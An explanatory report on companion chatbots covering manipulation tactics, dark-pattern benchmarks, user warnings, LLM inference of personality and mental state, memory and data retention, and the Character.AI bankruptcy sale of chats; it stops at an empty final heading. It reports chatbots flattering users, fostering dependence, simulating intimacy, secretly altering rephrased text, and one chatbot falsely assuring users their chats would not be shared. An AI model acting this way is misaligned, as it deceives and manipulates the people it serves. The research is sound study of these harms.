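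Whether such messages serve the user depends largely on what the user asked for. Suppose Tom has quarrelled with his sister about her wedding and asks a chatbot to remind him on Sunday to ring her. The reminder works if he rings her, even if he never opens the app. Now suppose he asked for nothing, and on Sunday his phone shows "I keep thinking about what your sister said." This message uses something he confided, and it achieves the company's aim only if he replies. A daily briefing falls in between, because he has agreed to receive it but has not chosen each item. If it mentions the quarrel alongside the weather and his first meeting, he may find that thoughtful or intrusive.

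When a chatbot brings up a past detail unprompted, it isn't necessarily a trick. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants liked it when her companion suddenly mentioned a small detail from days earlier, and took it as a sign that he cared. A company could test whether people want such messages by comparing users who have to switch them on with users who have to switch them off. None of the accounts above measures how many people the messages bring back.

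### Tactics that users miss

Several groups have tried to list the ways chatbots manipulate people. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), written by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, applies the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. In one of its examples, as Chen and Hiniker summarise it, the deception can begin with what the app offers. Replika promises "friendship" or a "relationship", which implies that a chatbot can provide something comparable to a human one. On this view, an app could mislead people without using a farewell hook.

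*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 tactics drawn from earlier research and 482 reported chatbot incidents. It groups them by what the chatbot influences: how long people engage, what they believe, what they decide, what private information they reveal, and whether they can check an answer. Its definition covers tactics that emerge from training as well as those that someone designed, because outsiders usually can't tell them apart.

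The researchers then showed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, a pair of replies for each tactic, one manipulative and one neutral. They asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that either reply was manipulative. Nearly everyone noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep (31 of 34) or posed as a licensed counsellor (29). Far fewer noticed padding, meaning overlong answers and unnecessary follow-up questions (19), or excessive flattery (17). The least recognised tactic was reusing material from undisclosed training sources (15).

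Shi and colleagues class three tactics as prolonging engagement: padding, flattery and simulated intimacy. Thirty-one people recognised simulated intimacy, but the scenario was an extreme one in which a character turned sexual with a 14-year-old. A companion chatbot that slowly becomes more affectionate towards an adult would probably be harder to spot.

Participants missed tactics mostly because the tactics looked like ordinary good manners. Users expect a chatbot to be friendly and thorough, so participants had no reason to question praise or a long answer. One found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot congratulated a user on stopping medication. Some participants recognised a tactic but liked it because it was comforting or entertaining. The study also made tactics easier to spot than they normally are, by showing a neutral reply next to the manipulative one and asking participants to look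 for problems.

### Testing chatbots automatically

If users miss these tactics, someone else has to look for them, and reading conversations by hand is slow. The best-known automated test is *DarkBench*, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025. It consists of 660 prompts in six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, which here means fostering a sense of friendship
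- sycophancy
- anthropomorphism, such as a claim to have feelings
- harmful generation
- sneaking, such as altering the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased

Each prompt gives a chatbot a chance to use one of these patterns, and other language models judge whether it did. Across 14 models, the judges found a dark pattern in about half of the conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. The rate for user retention reached 97% in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

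The prompts were written to provoke dark patterns, so these rates do not mean that half of ordinary conversations contain one. As Shi and colleagues point out, the test also leaves out users, so it cannot show whether anyone would notice or mind. Each conversation is a single prompt and reply, so the test cannot detect tactics that build up over time, such as a chatbot asking for reassurance every morning.

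Newer tests use longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models. The simulated users had goals and personalities, and pressed the chatbot to misbehave. For example, one might insist that the chatbot choose a course for her, then mention that the enrolment deadline was close. Another model judged the results against 809 criteria, most of which concern general wellbeing, such as learning, health or privacy. Only a few concern engagement, including whether a chatbot avoids encouraging excessive use.

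The models showed the desired behaviour in 69% of the tests for good behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53% of the tests for harmful behaviour, and in 45% of those for psychological harms. They also encouraged dependence more often when the simulated user was a teenager. These results come from tests that put the models under pressure, which the researchers' own reviewers rated as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they checked.

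Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the judge more thoroughly than most. Human experts agreed with it in 83% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about half expected from guessing. When it judged the same conversations three times, it gave the same answer every time for 82.5% of them. This is good enough to compare broad areas but leaves a lot of room for error on any single criterion. The use of models from the ten under test to judge the conversations and play the users could also bias the results.

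A chatbot's score on one test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the ranking of models by how much they manipulate changed from task to task, and that the most extreme rates of manipulation appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted it. *CogManip* (2026), another multi-turn benchmark, criticises earlier tests for covering too few tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that no test without people can fully measure manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

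Automated tests are still useful for comparing successive versions of a model. But to learn how a companion app behaves, it is probably better to test the app itself, as De Freitas and colleagues did, because the app adds a character, stored memories and notifications to the underlying model. Any of these can change how it treats someone who wants to leave.

### Do warnings help?

A tool that detects dark patterns could also warn people while they chat. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the conversation and barks when a classifier detects a dark pattern. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot instructed to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies. For instance, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the one listed next to it.

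The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read about dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. The other two got warnings during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

| Help given | Share of manipulative suggestions followed |
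|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference, reducing the share of people who chose the worse hotel from 50% to 13%. Requiring a written answer seems to have made the warning less effective, but the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

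The warnings did not make people better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged 4% of the flattering replies but followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery. By comparison, half of the participants noticed flattery in the pairs that Shi and colleagues presented. The two studies used different replies and questions, but the gap suggests that people notice much less when busy with a task.

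It is not entirely clear why the warnings worked. The classifier raised an average of about four false alarms per person in the group with dismissible warnings, and the warnings may have made people more wary of every suggestion, including good ones. The experiment also tested whether people followed advice, not how long they kept chatting, and no participant was trying to end a conversation. So a warning that helps someone reject an overpriced hotel might do little for someone who wants to hear one more thing a companion chatbot has promised to tell them.

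## What can a chatbot infer about a user's psychology?

A company needs a psychological profile of a user to adapt a farewell hook or a compliment to that person. Researchers have been testing for more than a decade how much of such a profile they can build from ordinary online records. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their personality test scores, with correlations from about 0.3 for conscientiousness to 0.4 for openness. The method needed many people who had already taken the test, because a program had to learn which likes went with which traits.

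Language models can make such predictions without special training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave them comments from public Reddit profiles and asked for each writer's location, income and other attributes. The best model got up to 85% of these right on its first guess. In one example, a commenter complains of waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that suggests Melbourne.

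For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to work out who had written the rest. They graded it with the F1 score, which counts both missed and false matches and is 1 for a perfect result. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. A conventional machine-learning model scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was much better at country but hardly better at age. (Country is also easier than it sounds, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian.)

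Many of the errors followed stereotypes. In its explanations, the model treated technical topics as evidence that a user was a man and fluent English as evidence that a user was American. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. People who fit the stereotypes lose more privacy, while the model is more likely to build a false profile of someone like a female programmer in Lagos.

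### From messages to scores

A language model can infer things that a user hasn't stated. In an example from *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The model can make a plausible guess about her health and how she gets on with her manager, although she has described neither.

The simplest way to get a personality score is direct prompting, in which a developer gives the model a conversation and asks it to rate the user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. The model can also fill in a personality questionnaire on the user's behalf. One short questionnaire, the BFI-10, has two statements for each trait. Those for conscientiousness are "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". If the model gives a user 4 for laziness and 3 for thoroughness, the program reverses the laziness score to 2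 and averages it with the thoroughness score, giving 2.5 for conscientiousness.

A chatbot can also update a profile after every message. David, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ProfiLLM*, describe a system that does this for computing skills, which it divides into 23 topics. It assigns each message to one or more topics and scores the skill shown from 1 to 5. "How can I decrypt .locky files encrypted by ransomware?" gets 5 for knowledge of malware, while "My PC wants money to free my locked files" gets 2. The system then combines the new score with the old one:

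new profile = α × message score + (1 − α) × old profile

α = 0.8 / (1 + 0.1 × i)

Here i is the message number and α is the weight that message gets. The first message has a weight of 73% and the tenth 40%, so later messages change the profile less.

David and colleagues tested the system on 263 simulated users and five graduate students. After one message, the average error fell by 65% for simulated novices and 55% for simulated experts, but it rose by 75% for intermediate users. This is probably because every profile starts at 3, which is already about right for an intermediate user.

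### What four messages reveal

Suppose Grace sends a chatbot four messages in one night. The table separates what she states from what the chatbot could reasonably infer and what would only be a guess.

| Grace's message | Stated | Fair inference | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me ask my manager to swap my Thursday shift. I've got a hospital appointment." | She works shifts and has an appointment. | She can't change her hours without permission. | She is seriously ill. |
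| "Less grovelling, please. He already thinks I'm unreliable." | She believes her manager has a low opinion of her. | She is worried about how he will react. | She is low in conscientiousness. |
| "It's 2 a.m. and I'm awake again." | She is awake at 2 a.m., and not for the first time. | Her sleep is irregular. | She is depressed. |
| "My sister usually calms me down, but she's just had a baby." | Her sister has a baby and is usually a comfort to her. | She has less support than usual. | She is lonely and would pay for a companion app. |

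Any of the guesses could be right, but there are also ordinary explanations. The appointment might be a routine scan, and someone who works night shifts may well be awake at 2 a.m. on her days off. A profile that records only the conclusions leaves these out. Monteiro and colleagues' tool links each inference to the messages behind it and adds a confidence level, such as 78%. The confidence level also comes from a language model, so it isn't a measured error rate.

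Suppose a company applied ProfiLLM's rule to neuroticism, with a starting score of 3, and its model scored Grace's four messages 3, 4, 5 and 4. Her profile would rise to 4.5 after the third message and end the night at 4.2. If she sent two calm messages the next day, each scored 2, it would drop to 2.5. Neuroticism does not change that fast, so the score would mostly reflect her mood. To measure her personality, the company would need to give each message much less weight.

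### How accurate are personality scores?

Researchers usually test a model's personality scores by comparing them with a questionnaire that the same people fill in about themselves.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot one of three instructions for each user. It was told to secretly assess the user's Big Five personality traits, told to get to know the user, or told only that it was a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored each user's traits from the transcript. The average correlation between these scores and a 60-item questionnaire was 0.44 when the chatbot was told to assess traits, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it was told only that it was a helpful assistant.

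*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, by Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), found weaker evidence that language models can infer personality. Three models read transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults discussed recent emotional and social experiences. Of these adults, 518 had also completed the BFI-10, a short personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire results was 0.25 for a trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single statement ("tends to be lazy"). In a separate check, a model that scored the same transcripts three times gave nearly the same trait scores each time, so scores can be consistent even when they are inaccurate.

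In the third study, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people to have 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. One began, "Tell me about a recent mistake you made. How did you handle it?" A second model scored all the transcripts together, and the researchers compared its scores with those from the IPIP-50, a 50-item questionnaire.

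| Test | People | Correlations for the five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues: assessing the user | about 190 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Peters and colleagues: getting acquainted | about 190 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Peters and colleagues: helpful assistant | about 190 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| Zhu and colleagues: interviews | 518 | 0.25 at most |
| Matšenas and colleagues: guided chats | 33 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

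Matšenas and colleagues found no significant difference between the average chat and questionnaire scores for three traits, but this doesn't show that the scores are statistically equivalent, as they claim. A sample of 33 could easily miss a difference, and two methods can have the same average and still disagree about most individuals. The correlations are also uncertain with so few people. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.68.

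News reports can make such results sound stronger than they are. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reported that a model detected traits with up to 61% accuracy. The underlying study, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), used 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. Its models sorted people into three groups for each trait, so random guessing would be right a third of the time if the groups were equal in size. The models beat chance in "multiple cases", which implies that they sometimes did not. For extraversion, conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If that baseline was one in three, the model was right 48% of the time.

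### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably what the chatbot asks. People who want a spreadsheet formula may reveal little about how sociable they are, but a chatbot can ask how they spent the weekend. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, it made little difference whether the researchers told people to have a natural conversation or to use the chatbot however they liked. The instructions given to the chatbot mattered much more.

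People also found the version that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was getting to know them, and they liked the plain assistant less. Personal questions are part of the product in companion apps, so a company can use the same questions to make conversations more enjoyable and its profiles of users more accurate.

A shorter questionnaire also lowers the correlation, even if the model's judgement is just as good, because two statements per trait give a noisier measure than ten or twelve. If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with people's real traits, and 60% of the variation in the questionnaire scores is real rather than noise, the measured correlation would be 0.4 × √0.6, or about 0.31. This noise could explain part of the poor result with the BFI-10, but not correlations near zero.

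More text does not always help. In the interview study, a model given about 1,000 words produced higher correlations than one given the full transcript. The topic may matter more than the length, since those interviews focused on stressful events, and firefighters and patients might all sound anxious when describing them. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got better results from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Without special training for the task, seven commercial models agreed with people's self-reports about as well as, or better than, other people's ratings typically do. Averaging all the models' scores worked best.

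Studies differ even on which traits are easiest to infer. Conscientiousness was the best-predicted trait in the interviews, but Desmarais reports that the model trained on ChatGPT histories predicted it poorly. A company therefore cannot assume that a method tested on one kind of conversation will work on another.

### Do newer models do better?

In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (October 2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to reanalyse the interviews with the same 518 people. Asking the model for scores still gave weak and inconsistent results. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the older GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the transcripts and questionnaire scores and tested it on the rest. In the better of two training runs, the correlation between its scores and the questionnaire scores reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63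 for agreeableness. Openness remained difficult to predict.

Those are high figures for this field, but they come from a test on only about 104 people. The interviews came from five earlier studies of groups such as firefighters, college students and people with multiple sclerosis. If the groups differ in their average traits, a model could do well partly by recognising which group someone belongs to, which would not help with a chatbot's ordinary users.

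Still, training on labelled examples seems to matter more than using a newer model. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that the more a model was customised, the better its personality ratings agreed with people's self-reports. A chatbot company could get labelled examples by persuading a few thousand users to take a personality quiz.

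GPT-5 mini is a small model from August 2025, so these tests may underestimate what the best current models can infer. But a more capable model cannot recover information that a conversation doesn't contain, and a few requests for recipes may not show how conscientious someone is.

### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a whole group, but it can be turned into a chance of being right about one person. Suppose a company wants to know whether Grace is above or below the median for extraversion. If real and inferred scores both follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) and have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance of guessing correctly is

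1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.3 this is 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or about 60%. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

| Correlation | Share of variation explained | Chance of picking the right half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.44 | 19% | 65% |
| 0.72 | 52% | 76% |

GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance when it acted as a plain assistant in the experiment by Peters and colleagues, and even the best fine-tuned result would put about one person in four in the wrong half.

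Weak predictions can still be useful to a company with millions of users. Suppose it wants to reach the most neurotic tenth of them and picks the tenth with the highest inferred scores. If inferred and actual scores have a correlation of 0.3, about 22% of the users it picks would belong to the group it wants, more than twice the 10% expected from picking at random, though nearly four in five would still be wrongly selected.

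Correlations also do not show whether a model's ratings are consistently too high or too low. If a model rated everyone's anxiety a point too high, the correlation would not change, but a company that treated everyone scoring above 4 as anxious would mislabel many people. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) found such shifts when two models read the Facebook posts of 1,214 Italians. Both models rated them as less agreeable and conscientious, and more extraverted, than they had rated themselves.

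### Mood, depression and vulnerability

Wrongly inferring that a user is depressed can do much more harm than wrongly inferring that they are adventurous, which may lead to a few odd travel suggestions. People give chatbots plenty of material for such judgements. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Nearly 12% of the messages with personal information, or about one in 25 of all messages, concerned mental state, personality or mood. Zaman and Garimella also warn that a description of fear or detachment is not enough to establish a diagnosis.

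Some evidence suggests that language models can detect mental health problems. The personality scores that Wright and colleagues obtained also predicted mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, these included whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. But the participants were recording their thoughts and daily lives for researchers, so the result does not show that a chatbot could detect depression from everyday requests.

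Even a good depression detector would produce many false alarms, because most users are not depressed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, and a model identifies 80% of them and correctly clears 80% of the others. It would flag 80 depressed users, miss the other 20, and wrongly flag 180 people who are not depressed, so only about 31% of its flags would be right.

Which of these outcomes is worst depends on what the company does with the flags. If it shows flagged users a helpline number, the 180 false alarms are a minor nuisance and the 20 missed people are the serious failure. If it uses the flags to decide which users the chatbot pleads with to stay when they say goodbye, the 80 correct flags probably do the most harm. Greater accuracy therefore helps users only if the company acts in their interests.

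A chatbot can also respond to a user's vulnerability without anyone creating a profile. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback did this. There is then no score for the user to see or an auditor to check.

### Why inaccurate profiles convince people

People are not very reliable judges of how accurate a profile of them is. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played an investment game and completed sham astrology and personality assessments. They then read made-up predictions about their investing, attributed to an AI system, astrology or personality psychology. The baseline rating for the validity of a favourable AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, although they were equally baseless. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI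 ones.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) connects results like these to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as uniquely true of themselves. "You can be sociable, but you sometimes need time alone" fits nearly everyone. If a chatbot tells Grace that she is more resilient than she realises, she may well believe it without evidence.

The guided-chat study gives another reason for doubt. Participants rated both their chatbot profile and their questionnaire profile about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. But the scores in the two profiles correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, so the profiles must have differed noticeably for many people.

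The most favourable figure for chatbots comes from Monteiro and colleagues, who showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. However, users are better placed to judge a statement about their plans or relationships than a flattering remark about their character. The sample was also small, and the participants had picked half of the inferences themselves because those inferences stood out to them.

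Participants did notice some mistakes, especially factual ones. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It got another person's name wrong and treated a third person's single request as a habit. These errors came from misreading whose information was in the chat or how often something had happened, so a better personality test would not fix them.

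Most participants were more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which got an average comfort rating of 1.7 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for those that were neither. One woman was taken aback when the system suggested that she might be socially isolated. She had not expected her earlier conversations to reveal this, though she did not say it was wrong.

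## What do companies store from conversations, and how do they use it?

A chatbot can infer things about a user from old conversations only if the company has kept them. Companies keep the transcripts, and many turn them into short notes that the chatbot reads later. They may also use the transcripts to train new models or choose advertisements. Users can usually delete a transcript or a note, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

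### How chatbot memory works

Talking to a language model does not change it. Unless something reminds it, the model starts each conversation knowing nothing about the last one. Chatbot memory gets round this by storing text about the user and adding it to the model's input. Suppose Grace, who wrote those late-night messages about her shifts and her sister, uses a chatbot with memory:

1. **Extract.** During or after a conversation, a model picks out details that may matter later and saves them as notes, such as "works shifts" and "sister has just had a baby".
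2. **Summarise.** From time to time, a model condenses many conversations into a paragraph: "Often writes at night. Dislikes emails that grovel."
3. **Retrieve.** When Grace writes again, a program looks for the notes that bear on her new message.
4. **Insert.** The program pastes those notes into the input along with her message, and the model reads it all as one text.

The usual way to search the notes is to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares two lists a and b with the formula

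similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose Grace's new message, "Write to my manager about next week's rota", becomes (0.8, 0.6). The note about her shifts is (0.6, 0.8) and the one about the baby is (−0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.96 and 0, so the program inserts the note about her shifts and leaves out the baby. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. If there are only a few notes, the program can skip the search and paste them all.

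Products combine these steps differently. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has used both saved memories, which are notes like those in the first step, and information from past chats. Anthropic's Claude writes a summary, refreshes it about once a day, and can also search old conversations.

Memory saves users from repeating themselves. Grace doesn't have to explain her shifts every time she wants help with an email, and someone with a long illness doesn't have to retell its history to get a sensible answer. In a companion app, memory is a large part of what people pay for, because it's hard to feel friendship with something that forgets every conversation. Memory could also make a chatbot safer, since a month of messages sent at 2 a.m. might be a reason to suggest seeing a doctor, even though one such message means little.

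Memory also has drawbacks. A system can mistake a single request for a habit, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic. A summary is also much quicker to read than the conversations behind it, so anyone who gets into Grace's account could learn in a minute what she revealed over a year.

### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT users can read and delete their saved memories, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that neither uses nor creates memories. But when OpenAI extended memory to past chats in 2025, it did not give users a full list of what ChatGPT had drawn from those chats. Claude users can read and edit its memory summary. Google's Gemini and Meta AI also let people delete what they have asked the chatbot to remember.

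Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete the memories saved from it. A user who wants to remove a saved note about her sister, for example, would have to delete both the note and the conversation it came from. OpenAI has said it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons.

A court order can require a company to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025, the judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI could stop preserving new chats that September, but it still had to keep data from the intervening months, including chats that users had deleted using the controls correctly.

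Training is harder to undo. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that a model may retain personal information from its training data, and that people can sometimes recover it. Deleting the original chats would not prove that the model had lost this information, and ordinary users have no setting that makes a company destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has occasionally ordered companies to do so. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy specified children's data and any models built from it. It had already imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo app, over biometric data.

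### What the policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. The policies often left out essential information. The researchers studied the policies rather than the companies' systems, so their findings concern what the companies allow themselves to do.

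Anthropic had only recently joined the other companies in training on consumers' chats by default. It did not do so until August 2025, when it asked users whether to allow it, with the switch already set to "on".

The table compares consumer terms as of late 2025 for the first four companies and late 2026 for Character.AI. Business customers usually get stricter terms. The Character.AI entries draw on Jones, who cites the company's disclosure about training, and on TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

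| Company | Training on chats | How long it keeps them | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Staff and contractors may read some, for example to investigate abuse |
| Google | Yes, while the user's activity setting is on | 18 months by default, but up to three years for reviewed chats | Reviewers read some chats, detached from the account |
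| Meta | Yes, with no general opt-out in the United States | No fixed limit | People may review chats |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user leaves the switch on | Up to five years if training is on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Mainly chats sent as feedback or flagged for safety |
| Character.AI | Yes | Stores every exchange on its servers | Extent unclear |

Companies can keep some data for longer than their headline retention periods suggest. If reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years even if the user deletes the chat, because it has already separated that copy from the account. Anthropic's longest headline period is five years, but if its safety systems flagged a chat as breaking the rules, it could keep the chat for two years and the scores those systems gave it for seven.

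A user's settings can affect how long their conversations are stored more than their choice of company does. Someone who uses Claude with training switched on leaves conversations in storage for much longer than someone who uses ChatGPT with training switched off and regularly deletes old chats. If the two swapped settings, the ChatGPT user's conversations would stay in storage much longer.

### How conversations are used for advertising

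The biggest change since the Stanford study has been in advertising. A company can choose an advertisement based on what someone is asking now or on what it has stored about them. If Grace asks which mattress suits a bad back and sees a mattress advertisement, the company needed only her current question and could delete it immediately afterwards. If she asks for a pasta recipe and sees an advertisement for a sleep tracker, the company has probably used something she wrote before.

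In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. People could adjust their advertising preferences, but the only way to opt out of this use of their chats was not to use the AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

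When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said it would match them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. Users can turn personalisation off and clear the data used for it. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers would get only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks, and not anyone's chats or memories.

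Both companies restrict advertising based on sensitive topics, but in different ways. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose advertisements. OpenAI said it would not place advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health, mental health and politics, or show them to users it believes to be under 18. OpenAI's rule protects Grace from seeing an advertisement while she describes her insomnia, but it does not by itself stop that conversation from affecting which advertisement she sees next to a recipe the following day. Preventing that would also require a rule about which past chats OpenAI may use to choose advertisements.

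Neither kind of exclusion deals fully with indirect clues. King gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes. A filter might class the conversation as cooking, although it suggests a health problem. An advertiser could then reach people with heart disease fairly well by targeting people interested in low-salt food, without using any conversation labelled "health".

An assistant does not have to carry advertising, and in February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude would remain ad-free. But a company can break such a promise, and one in financial trouble may have little left to sell except its product and its data.

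### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company planned to keep the app running during the sale and wind it down if nobody wanted to operate it, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Disney made a $20 million opening bid for part of the company's assets, mainly a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of its technology. The bid did not include the app or its users' chats.

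That left the question of who would get the chats. On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court of nine conditions that any sale of the app or its data would have to meet. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that they included:

- effective age checks
- an end to characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
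- no use of chats to train models unless users had agreed to it
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account and not just one device

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the archive of Character.AI chats includes sexual conversations with children, and chats in which people told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address (a number that can reveal a user's rough location). The company also assigned risk scores to users it had flagged.

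#### What users had been told

Character.AI's privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

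The office also quoted the chatbot's answer to users who asked whether it would share their conversations: "Not without your explicit permission." The chatbot described itself as a safe and confidential space. A chatbot has no control over what its maker does with stored chats, so this promise gave users no protection. But a worried user is much more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy.

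#### The contract

In early November the company published a template contract for buyers of the app. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that it contained none of the states' nine conditions. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would also take on some of the company's debts.

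In the signed contract, Character.AI made formal statements to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed once the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, adds that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent. The order also had to shield the buyer from claims over past conversations and could not impose duties that the buyer had not accepted.

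Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley in October that the old privacy policy would still bind the buyer, although the buyer could change its practices if users consented. But after seeing the contract, 42 attorneys general argued in late November that the buyer would not have to follow the policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on. They asked the court to reject the terms and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They had also objected to the Disney licence, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

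The company first asked the court to keep the name of the bid's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. It then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as the backer, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

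#### The winning bid

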